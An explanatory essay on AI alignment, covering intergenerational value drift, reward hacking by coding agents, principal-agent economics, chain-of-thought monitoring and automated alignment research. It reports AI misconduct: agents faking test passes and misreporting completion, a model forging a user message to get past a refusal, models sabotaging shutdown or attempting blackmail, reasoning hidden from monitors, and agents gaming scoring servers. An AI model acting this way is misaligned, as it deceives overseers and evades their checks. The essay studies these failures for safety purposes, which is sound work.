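Founders cannot safely assume this, and it is hard to check even afterwards. People nearly always prefer their own values to their grandparents', and would even if their values had become worse. The young Russian expected his older self to be corrupted, but the older man presumably thought he had grown up. How the change came about is better evidence than the successors' approval. A society that changed its mind through open argument and experience has a better claim to have learned something than one that changed it under censorship or conquest. Korsgaard's distinction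 between changes people make and changes imposed on them is similarly useful here.

Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, suggest that people who want to help distant generations might try to make institutions "better at getting better", for instance by encouraging experiments, instead of designing an ideal system for them. Successors would be asked to preserve a way of correcting mistakes and could decide the rest themselves. The opposite is lock-in, where one set of aims becomes permanent. Schmidt and Barrett report fears that dictators could use AI surveillance and longer lifespans to keep power for a very long time, or that a very powerful AI system might permanently keep whatever goals it started with. Lock-in would completely solve the founder's problem of drifting aims, but it would also make the founder's mistakes permanent.

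### AI systems as descendants

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that most fear of AI is fear of the future. People worry that AI systems will become more capable than humans, want different things and take over the running of the world. Hanson replies that our human descendants would do all of this too. Our ancestors would have found many of our values strange or shocking, and if that pattern continues, our descendants' values will seem at least as strange to us. Our descendants will also be richer and more powerful than we are, and we will have no control over them.

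AI systems are descendants in a cultural sense, since people build them and train them on human writing. Hanson thinks people who accept strange human descendants but dread strange artificial ones are biased against minds unlike their own. The only sure way to prevent either kind would be to hold back change everywhere, which he considers a worse danger.

The argument works well against anyone who objects to AI only because its values might differ from ours, but it does not show that the size and speed of the difference are unimportant. In the calculation above, the limit for leaving decisions to successors is σ²/d². If aims drifted at 2 units a year instead of 0.2, the limit would fall from 100 years to one. Someone can therefore, without contradiction, trust the next few human generations and distrust successors who might differ from us as much within a decade as our descendants will in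 a thousand years.

Human descendants also inherit much the same bodies and emotions as their ancestors, as well as a culture, so they will very probably still feel pain, love their children and enjoy company. Nobody knows whether AI systems feel anything. If they do not, a world with only AI systems in it might be full of activity but have nobody to benefit from it. Hanson can reply that training on human writing may pass on more of human nature than critics expect, and that future people may alter their own minds drastically. Both are possible, but they are guesses about how large the differences will be, and his comparison was meant to show that the size of the differences does not matter.

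The timing of the handover also differs. Human generations replace each other as older people die, and parents usually have about twenty years to influence a child who is still weaker than they are. AI systems could displace people who are still alive and have not agreed to be displaced. Hanson answers that law and property could protect these people as they protect the retired now. But the retired can also vote, and most of the younger people they depend on have ageing parents of their own.

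Developers can test a system before they release it, though for months rather than decades, and they may come to rely on older AI systems to assess the newer ones. Developers can also delay a new system, whereas no earlier generation could postpone having children until it understood what they would want.

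## AI coding agents that pass the test without doing the task

Hanson compared descendants with AI systems that may one day run the world. People already delegate work to AI coding agents, and developers have counted how often these agents do something other than the task. A coding agent is a language model that can read and change files and run programs on a computer. A user describes a task in plain language, and the agent works on it alone before reporting back.

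### How an agent fakes a repair

Programmers check their code with tests, short programs that run the code on an example and compare the result with the right answer. Suppose a shop's website has code that calculates delivery charges, and one of the code's 40 tests fails. The shop's programmer asks an agent to make all the tests pass.

1. The agent runs the tests. The failing one expects a charge of £31.50 for a 12 kg parcel to Norway, but the code gives £29.
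2. The agent changes a few lines and runs the tests again. The same test fails.
3. After several more attempts, it adds a rule for this case alone: if the parcel weighs 12 kg and is going to Norway, charge £31.50.
4. All 40 tests pass, and the agent reports that it has corrected the charges.
5. A week later a customer sends a 13 kg parcel to Norway and pays the wrong price.

The agent could also have deleted the test or changed its expected answer to £29. *Reward Hacking in Claude Code RL Training* describes a cruder version, in which a model prints the expected answers instead of writing a general method. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* describes two tricks that interfere with the testing itself: stopping the program early with the signal that means success, and redefining "equals" so that every comparison returns true.

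This is reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its measure of success without doing the intended task. Agents can learn it through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. If a special case for Norway scores as well as a real repair, training encourages both, and the special case is easier to find. Reward hacking is older than coding agents. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game. The system circled a group of targets, collecting points, and never finished the race.

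The programmer can read every line the agent changed, so the agent's action is not strictly hidden. But reading takes time, which the programmer was trying to save by using an agent, and one odd rule is easy to miss among hundreds of new lines. The false report in step 4 makes the rule even harder to catch. If the agent had added the same rule and said so, the programmer would have known that the job was unfinished.

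### Measured rates of cheating

Testers can measure cheating by giving a model coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly and counting how often it tries to cheat instead of saying so. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs this test and publishes the results in system cards, the reports that developers issue with new models. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 45% for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic also repeated the test with an added instruction not to cheat.

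| Model | Tried to cheat by default | Tried to cheat when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 27.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

All the figures are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 attempts per model. With so few attempts, the differences in the middle column could easily be due to chance. The fall from 45% to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 is probably real. So Opus 4.7 cheated about as often as older models when nobody mentioned cheating, but a single instruction reduced its cheating more than theirs.

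Instructions do not always help. In similar tests, where a model attempts impossible tasks through a computer's screen, *Reward Hacking* reports that the rate for Opus 4.6 rose from 24.0% by default to 31.6% with the instruction. The rate for Mythos Preview fell from 13.3% to 3.8%.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested for false reports instead. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, and the model falsely reported completing it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI included Apollo's tests in its system card for GPT-5.5. The 29% and Anthropic's 45% measure different things, so they do not show which company's model is more honest. Neither rate applies to ordinary work, most of which is possible.

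Developers also look for cheating during training, where the tasks are more varied. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, counts how often a model tried to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. On a large group of coding tasks, earlier models were rewarded for such cheating in 0.12% to 0.44% of their attempts at a task, and Mythos 5.1 in about 0.06%. Unrewarded tries were much more common. On the tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with recent models, each model tried to cheat in roughly 20% to 28% of its attempts, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate.

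On a shared set of tasks, a separate check flagged 0.59% of final reports by Opus 4.6 and 0.18% of those by Mythos 5.1 as clearly contradicting what the model had done.

An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, counted the cases of rewarded cheating. It may have missed methods that it could not have thought of itself, so part of the improvement could be cheating that went undetected. Anthropic had a similar problem with the tasks it used to train models to operate computers. It had checked those tasks, but often with older, less capable models that could not find all the loopholes. When it audited the tasks again, about half either rewarded cheating or made it possible.

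OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, but its later tests show GPT-6 Astra doing better than GPT-5.6 Sol. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, the company built a test of whether a model stays within its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that Sol, without the safeguards used in its products, went beyond the target 48% of the time, and that Astra never did. OpenAI also ran a broader test that simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, and found that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. The broader result is probably the better guide to everyday work, because the other test was built around a failure the company already knew about.

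These rates do not rise or fall steadily as models become more capable. False completion reports rose from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the default rate on Anthropic's impossible tasks hardly changed over several models, and most measures for Mythos 5.1 and Astra are better than for earlier models. Task difficulty may matter more than model version, since Bowkis and colleagues note that such behaviour seems to get worse on harder tasks. People also give more capable models harder tasks. Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking in training becomes more difficult as models advance, so the recent improvements may not continue without sustained work.

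### An agent with several tasks

In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model that explains why a stronger reward for the measured part of a job can leave everyone worse off. The agent has several tasks, and the principal can measure only some of them. Working on one task makes it harder to work on the others, because the agent gets tired or runs out of time. A larger bonus for the measured tasks therefore leads the agent to put less effort into the rest.

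Suppose a human programmer puts x units of effort into passing tests and y units into making the code work in cases that no test covers. The next unit of effort on the tests costs her x + y/2, and the next unit on the rest costs y + x/2. Her pride in the work is worth 6 per unit in both. The employer, who can measure only the tests, adds a bonus of α for each unit of effort on them. She increases each kind of effort until another unit is no longer worth its cost:

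x + y/2 = 6 + α

y + x/2 = 6.

With no bonus, the programmer puts 4 units of effort into the tests and 4 into the rest of the task. Every 1.5 added to the bonus raises her effort on the tests by 2 and lowers her effort on the rest by 1. Code that passes its tests is of little use if it fails everywhere else, so suppose the code is worth 10xy to the employer, where x is her effort on the tests and y is her effort on the rest. The bonus moves money from the employer to the programmer, so it cancels out of their combined total.

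| Bonus per unit | Effort on tests | Effort on the rest | Value of the code | Programmer's pride minus effort cost | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 160 | 24 | 184 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 180 | 22.5 | 202.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 160 | 18 | 178 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps, but a bonus of 3 is worse than no bonus. With a bonus of 6, the programmer works harder on the tests than with a smaller bonus, but the code is worthless.

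When luck does not affect the measure, the best bonus is

α = B₁ − kB₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are what another unit of effort on the tests and on the rest would be worth to the employer, and k is how much effort on the rest each extra unit on the tests displaces. Here k is a half and the best bonus is about 1.4. If luck does affect the measure, the bonus should be smaller still, as with a single task. When the displaced work is valuable enough, the employer should pay a fixed salary and no bonus at all.

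Holmström and Milgrom gave the example of a teacher who might neglect to teach creative thinking if her pay depended on pupils' test scores. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the model to AI. A designer may think of fetching coffee as one task, but it includes a second, which is not hurting anyone on the way. They also suggest that the designer of a self-driving car may need to reward speed less than would otherwise be best, because speed is easy to reward and consideration for other drivers is not. Tests measure part of a coding agent's task, but it is harder to score whether the code works outside the tests, whether the agent leaves other files alone and whether it reports honestly.

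The model does not fit coding agents perfectly. Holmström and Milgrom's teacher does raise the test scores, whereas an agent that adds a rule for one parcel has not done even the measured task properly. A closer example, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take from George Baker and colleagues, is a garage that paid its mechanics for each completed repair. The mechanics told customers that their cars needed repairs when they did not. Paying less for each repair would help, but so would a second opinion on whether the car was broken. Hidden tests can serve as that second opinion for coding agents, if the agents cannot find them.

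### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

A reward function is the rule that scores what an AI system does in training. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare it with a contract, because people use both to try to specify in advance which conduct will be rewarded. Contracts are incomplete for several reasons, and most have a counterpart in AI. Designers cannot think of every situation, and working out more of them takes time and money. They also cannot reward a quality that no known method can detect, just as a court cannot enforce a term that nobody can verify. Designers may also leave gaps on purpose, planning to revise the rewards once they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that mistakes in reward functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

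"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" illustrates the problem with a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. The room is empty during training, but somebody later puts a vase in the robot's path. The robot knocks it over because its reward function does not mention vases. A human worker paid by the box will walk around the vase, even though her contract does not mention vases either. She knows that her employer would object, that a court might make her pay for the damage and that other employers might hear about it. She might also feel guilty. Laws and shared norms supply terms that her written contract leaves out.

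Those norms depend on the circumstances, so writing them into the robot would not solve the problem. Nobody would mind a broken vase if the boxes held equipment for badly injured patients, unless the vase were sacred, in which case even the patients might object strongly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think AI systems will need a way to work out what a particular community would accept, as the worker does.

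They wrote in 2018, and language models have since learned a great deal about human norms from human writing. A model that can explain employment law can recognise without being told that deleting a failing test does not fix the code, but it may still delete the test. Anthropic's system card describes a case in which Fable 5.1 asked a second AI agent to post a code review. The second agent refused because the user had not ordered it. Fable 5.1 noted this reason in its written reasoning, then started another agent with a fake message from the user. A safeguard blocked the attempt, and Anthropic found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

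The worker with the boxes knows the norm and has something to lose by breaking it, whereas Fable 5.1 seems to have had only the knowledge. An instruction not to cheat cut Opus 4.7's cheating rate on impossible tasks by almost three-quarters, even though it gives a capable model very little new information. This also suggests that a lack of knowledge is not the main problem.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest borrowing from Hart's theory of ownership. A business owner gains or loses from everything that happens to the business, including events no contract covers. An AI system that labels photographs for a social network could similarly earn rewards for the network's growth or reputation as well as for correct labels. A developer could reward a coding agent according to whether its code still worked a year later. This would catch the Norwegian parcel problem, but the result would arrive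 long after training had finished, and many things besides the agent's work would have affected it.

### Differences from employment

An employer mostly has to take people's aims as they are, whereas a developer can change an agent's aims through training. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that most people dislike work but AI agents need not. If developers could design rewards that prevented shirking, they would not need monitoring or contracts to do so. In the worked example of a bonus for success, the agent earned a rent of 10 because working cost it 6. If working cost it nothing, the rent would disappear.

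Training encourages whatever scores well, which may not be what the developer wanted. Anthropic's system card describes practice tasks that showed Mythos 5.1 a login screen without giving it a password. The training rewarded it for guessing common passwords, such as "admin123", or in extreme cases for creating new access keys. When Anthropic built new tasks of this kind, every Claude model it tested guessed passwords in every attempt, and Mythos 5.1 tried something more serious in about 20% of its attempts.

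Learning to cheat on coding tasks can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* describes an experiment in which researchers first taught a model about cheating methods through invented documents, which made up 1% of the text in that stage of training. They then trained it on real coding tasks where the methods worked. The model learned to cheat and also became willing to help malicious users and sabotage safety research. Preliminary work by Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, found that documents that only discuss such cheating can make a model do it more or less often. Developers have far more influence over an AI agent's character than employers have over an employee's, but they do not control it precisely.

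AI agents have no obvious counterpart to wages. A training score determines how training changes the agent, but the agent can't spend it. Once training is over, making a real repair leaves the agent no better off than faking one. The threat of dismissal may even be harmful. Hadfield and Koh cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, and in which a Claude model tried to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. These situations were artificial, but they give no reason to think that fear of replacement makes an AI agent work more honestly.

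Copies of a model also share its faults. If two human reviewers each miss 20% of special cases in code and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss only 4%. Two copies of a model that misses 20% might miss the same cases, and the second review would then add nothing. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors by AI agents to be more closely related than human errors because the agents share training data and often an underlying model. Anthropic's system card contains small signs of this. Mythos 5.1 graded work slightly more leniently when told that a Claude model had done it. After an outside tester found that Fable 5.1 had read files outside its test environment, a search showed that Fable 5 had used the same loophole. However, a developer can also correct a shared fault in every copy at once.

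### Whether the analogy holds

One objection to the analogy with employment is that economic theory takes the agent's wishes as given and asks how to pay and supervise the agent, whereas an AI developer is trying to build the wishes themselves. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, accepts part of this, writing that an AI system has no values of its own before somebody programs them, so it conflicts with its principal only because nobody can specify its objectives completely. Hadfield and Koh warn against simply relabelling the people in existing economic models as AI agents, because the evidence about how AI agents behave is too limited and may soon be out of date.

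*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that the theory applies wherever an agent knows things its principal does not and has different goals, whatever the agent is made of. The paper is mainly about systems in which one AI agent gives work to others. Each agent sees material its supervisor has not seen, nobody can fully interpret its internal calculations, and it may reveal only part of its reasoning. LaCroix also keeps the principal–agent framework despite the difference he describes, and adds that an AI system often has several principals who want different things. The user of a coding agent wants software that works, while the company that trained it may have rewarded it for passing tests.

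The theory seems more useful for predicting the problem than for solving it. The multi-task model predicts that an agent will neglect what nobody measures, and this prediction depends on how the rewards are set up, not on whether the agent enjoys being paid. But Rauba and his colleagues explain incentives using the example of a gold miner who won't work hard without a bonus, and a coding agent doesn't need a bonus to work hard.

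Choosing an agent carefully is easier with AI than with people. A developer can put the same model through thousands of trials before releasing it, and can rerun a conversation from an earlier point to see what else the model might have done. For its system card, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions on each model, using about 2,100 invented situations. But a model may behave better than usual when it thinks it is being tested, as a job applicant may in an interview. At the start of Mythos 5.1's reinforcement learning, the model mentioned a possible grader in most of its longer coding attempts, even though its instructions had not mentioned one.

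Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest another form of selection, similar to an insurer offering customers a choice of deductibles. A badly aligned agent has more to lose from human intervention, so an agent's willingness to ask for help might show that its aims are close to the user's. A badly aligned agent could defeat this check by asking only when it already agreed with the user, so the developer would have to consider what the agent asked about as well as how often.

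### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives developers a record that no employer has of an employee's thinking. A coding agent may write that it cannot find the fault and will add a special case instead. The finished code might not reveal this, so the reasoning meets Holmström's test for a useful signal because it shows something about the agent's conduct that the result does not. Developers usually have another AI model read the reasoning, because there is far too much for people to read.

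A coding agent's written reasoning is a useful signal only while the agent has no reason to hide what it is doing. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI lowered an agent's score in training whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. After enough of this training, the agent still cheated but hid its intention, so its reasoning made it look much more improved than it was. The researchers therefore advised developers not to put strong pressure on a model's written reasoning. Similarly, an unenforceable ban on private trade would have led the East India Company's employees to hide their trading rather than stop it.

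A developer can also penalise written reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses one such error, which affected 8% of Anthropic's training environments. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, the usual name for written reasoning.) It argues that somebody who read 100 random examples of what the scoring program received would probably have noticed the error. If each example had an 8% chance of containing it, the chance that none of the 100 did would be about 1 in 4,000, though the reader would still have had to know what to look for.

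Even reasoning that nobody has penalised can mislead a monitor. In a cybersecurity test that Anthropic had wrongly connected to the internet, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public site while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic later tried a new monitor on the record of this incident, the monitor relied on the model's reasoning, classed the surroundings as simulated and missed the attack. Other safeguards, which could block dangerous actions as they happened, would have stopped the attack. A developer therefore needs to check an agent's actions as well as its stated reasons.

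Models' reasoning may also become less informative as they improve. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, although it did better in the tests of its conduct. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 could control the content of its reasoning more reliably than nearly all of Anthropic's earlier models, and took this as weak evidence that it would be harder to monitor. Astra had a perfect score for staying within its authorised target, but this would be more reassuring if OpenAI could see more of its reasons for doing so.

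## AI systems set to do alignment research

The shop found out about the faked repair when a customer paid the wrong price. A mistake in alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, may stay hidden until someone has released a dangerous system that was judged safe based on the research. AI developers still want AI systems to do much of this research. The main reason, according to Carlsmith in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is that human researchers are scarce and slow, and will probably run out of time if AI systems speed up the development of more capable AI while safety work still depends on humans.

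Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, set out the usual plan in roughly these steps.

1. Developers build an agent that can run experiments, and satisfy themselves that it is not scheming, meaning that it is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own.
2. Many copies of the agent work with human researchers on ways to align the next model. Together they estimate how likely the next model is to be scheming.
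3. If the estimate is low enough, the developers put the new model to work, and it helps to align and assess its own successor.
4. People hand over more of the research each time, until the agents do most of it.

The plan relies on each model being only a little more capable than the last, so that the current one can handle the next. It also has each model inspect its own replacement. Aims could drift faster across models than they do across human generations, which takes decades, because a new model can arrive within months.

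### How much research AI systems already do

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimates how much of its research the company has delegated to Claude. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of the measured work without people.

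Claude also estimated its own share of the work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. One Claude model then studied how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and another assigned the ratings. It is hard to know whether an agent rating its own contribution would guess too high or too low.

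Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitoring system checked every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in August. A second system flagged about 100,000 records a week for another automated check and sent about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to human supervisors.

In one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development. It received about 12% of the computing power used for research that AI systems were driving. These figures may understate the effort put into safety, since safety research usually needs less computing power than training a new model.

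People still choose most of the goals. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a test on 129 moments when a human researcher had chosen a poor next step. The company's best model suggested a better one in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

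Outsiders can check only some of this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, drew on unusual access to the company, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could help other AI developers. METR said that much of the removed evidence could support more than one interpretation.

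### A weak teacher and a strong student

Anthropic's best-known test of automated alignment research concerns a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers imitate this by having a small, weak model label a set of examples, with some errors, and then training a larger model on those labels. Ideally, the larger model learns the intended task without copying the errors.

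The score, called performance gap recovered, is

(student − teacher)/(ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is how well the student does after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that is right 70% of the time scores 0.5. A score of 0.23 means that the student is right 64.6% of the time, and a score of 0.97 means 79.4%.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small, publicly available models. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and the best scored 0.23. The team then set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the same problem. After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, the agents' best score was 0.97. The agents cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour each.

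Each agent had its own workspace and a vague suggestion about where to begin, such as changing how much weight each example received. The agents chose their own experiments, shared results on a forum and sent their predictions to a server that returned a score. When none of the agents were given a suggestion, they soon settled on similar ideas and did worse, though Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) still puts their score at almost three times the human score. Giving the agents a fixed sequence of steps to follow also made the results worse.

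One method, which scored 0.75, used the strong model to find examples that were similar to each other. A label from the teacher was more likely to be wrong if it differed from the labels of similar examples, so the method trained on the half of the examples whose labels matched best. Wen and colleagues thought this idea rather alien, but they could follow it. They spent far less time checking the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them.

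The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 is not a fair measure of skill. The two researchers were tuning old methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also spent 800 hours on the problem, compared with about 112 for the researchers if they worked eight hours a day. But at $22 an hour, a developer can easily afford the extra agent time.

The researchers next tried the agents' two best methods on new subjects. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding, because it depended on the strong model's first guesses, which are poor for code.

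Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-scale commercial model. The method improved the result by half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, so the trial does not show whether the method that scored 0.97 would work on a commercial model. They suspect that they applied the method badly, since they tried only one simple way of finding out which reply the model preferred. They also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents started with.

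### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to score well that did not involve learning from a weak teacher. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to pick that answer and ignored the teacher. The coding task was to judge whether a program was correct, and agents ran the programs to find out. An agent also worked out which programs had come from the same AI model, and then which models' programs tended to be right.

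Agents also exploited the scoring server by changing their answer to one test question and resubmitting with the others unchanged. If the score went up, the new answer was correct. They did this for the five questions they were least sure about. In an extreme case, an agent trained models from many random starting points, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next batch.

Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. When they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten in hundreds of hours of research. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but 0.97 is probably still too high, because the agents could check the test score as often as they liked. The scores of 0.94 and 0.47 are better evidence, because the agents had developed that method on a different subject.

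Wen and colleagues had also set aside harder questions from the same subjects, which should have exposed shortcuts, but some shortcuts in mathematics and coding worked on those questions too. They therefore recommend testing the agents' ideas on completely new datasets.

### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to train bad behaviour out of a small model. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers already know how to measure, and for each one gave five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 up to 48 hours to find a method.

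Three to five standard tests, or benchmarks, measured each failure. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour that it closed, and its overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would score 43% overall, while an ordinary average would give it 63%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero overall. This discourages an agent from doing well on the easy benchmarks and neglecting the rest.

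| Failure | What the model does | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
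| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secretive steps to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The agents never saw the test questions, and Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark for each failure completely hidden. The top-scoring method improved on the original model in all ten hidden benchmarks. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and, in most cases, to conversations in which another AI system invented new ways to provoke the bad behaviour.

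The training probably made the models worse at following instructions. Their scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, so all ten methods passed the check on general ability. But ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance, and the check couldn't detect a drop of less than about 11 points.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. Agents that began with a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own. The agents cost about $4 an hour, not counting the training, and the researchers cost $150. However, the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about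 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents copied the format of a benchmark into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past a reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. The reviewer that confirmed the cheating was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have overlooked tricks that the agents also failed to recognise as cheating. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

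Their last experiment came closest to the plan of having each model align the next. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received only part of its alignment training. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set contained about 2,400 examples and brought the model to an alignment score of 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8, which received Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

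That is a striking result for so little data, but the score covered only the ten failures, and Sonnet 5 was training the model to do well on it. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks. People had also already identified the failures and worked out how to measure them. If a failure is new, or was too rare in earlier models for anyone to build a test for it, an agent has no score to improve.

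### How honest researchers could produce a misleading assessment

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no agent schemes. The agents might make a convincing case that the next model is safe, and the case might be wrong without anybody intending it.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers can't release a powerful system where it could do serious damage just to see whether it does. Developers have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it reveals about the real system. Bowkis and colleagues call such judgements "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning that they have no clear standard for a right answer and that people's opinions about the answer are systematically flawed.

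Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes in alignment research to be harder to find than people's. Training favours research that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Some will be mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", from which the model being tested could learn that it is in a test. Agents also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and later work may rest on arguments that no person can follow.

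In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. In alignment, the experiment that exposes one may be the release of a dangerous system.

Even if every piece of research is sound, somebody still has to combine the pieces into one estimate of the risk. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model is safe. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory is wrong, they may all be wrong.

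As an invented example, suppose that five checks each miss a serious flaw 20% of the time. The probability that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, if their errors are independent, and 20% if they all miss the same flaws. In a more realistic, intermediate case, one flaw in ten is invisible to every check, and each check independently misses 11% of the others, so it still misses about 20% overall. The last column of the table assumes that there was a 30% chance of a serious flaw before the checks, and that the checks never raise a false alarm.

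| How the checks' errors are related | Chance that all five miss a flaw | Chance of a flaw after five clean reports |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Half of each check's errors shared | 10% | 4% |
| Identical | 20% | 8% |

A developer who wrongly assumed the checks were independent would put the remaining risk at about 1 in 7,000 when it was really 1 in 25 or worse. More checks of the same kind would not help, because ten of them would all miss the 10% of flaws that none can detect. Even a fairly unreliable check of a different kind would help if it could detect some of those flaws.

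The plan also requires an assessment of each new model. If each assessment is 95% reliable and their errors are independent, the chance that ten in a row are correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To raise that chance to 95%, each would have to be about 99.5% reliable. Assessment may also get harder as models become more capable. If reliability fell by one percentage point each time, from 95% to 86%, the chance that all ten were correct would be about 37%.

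Shared errors have the opposite effect in a series. If the ten assessments were all right or all wrong together, they would all be right 95% of the time. But in the other 5%, no later assessment would correct the first mistake.

The 60% figure does not mean a 40% chance of disaster, because a wrong assessment does harm only if it passes a misaligned model, and people or later agents might still discover the mistake. But the assessments are unlikely to be independent, because a misaligned model that passes will help assess the next one. Anthropic similarly worries that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as those models build their successors.

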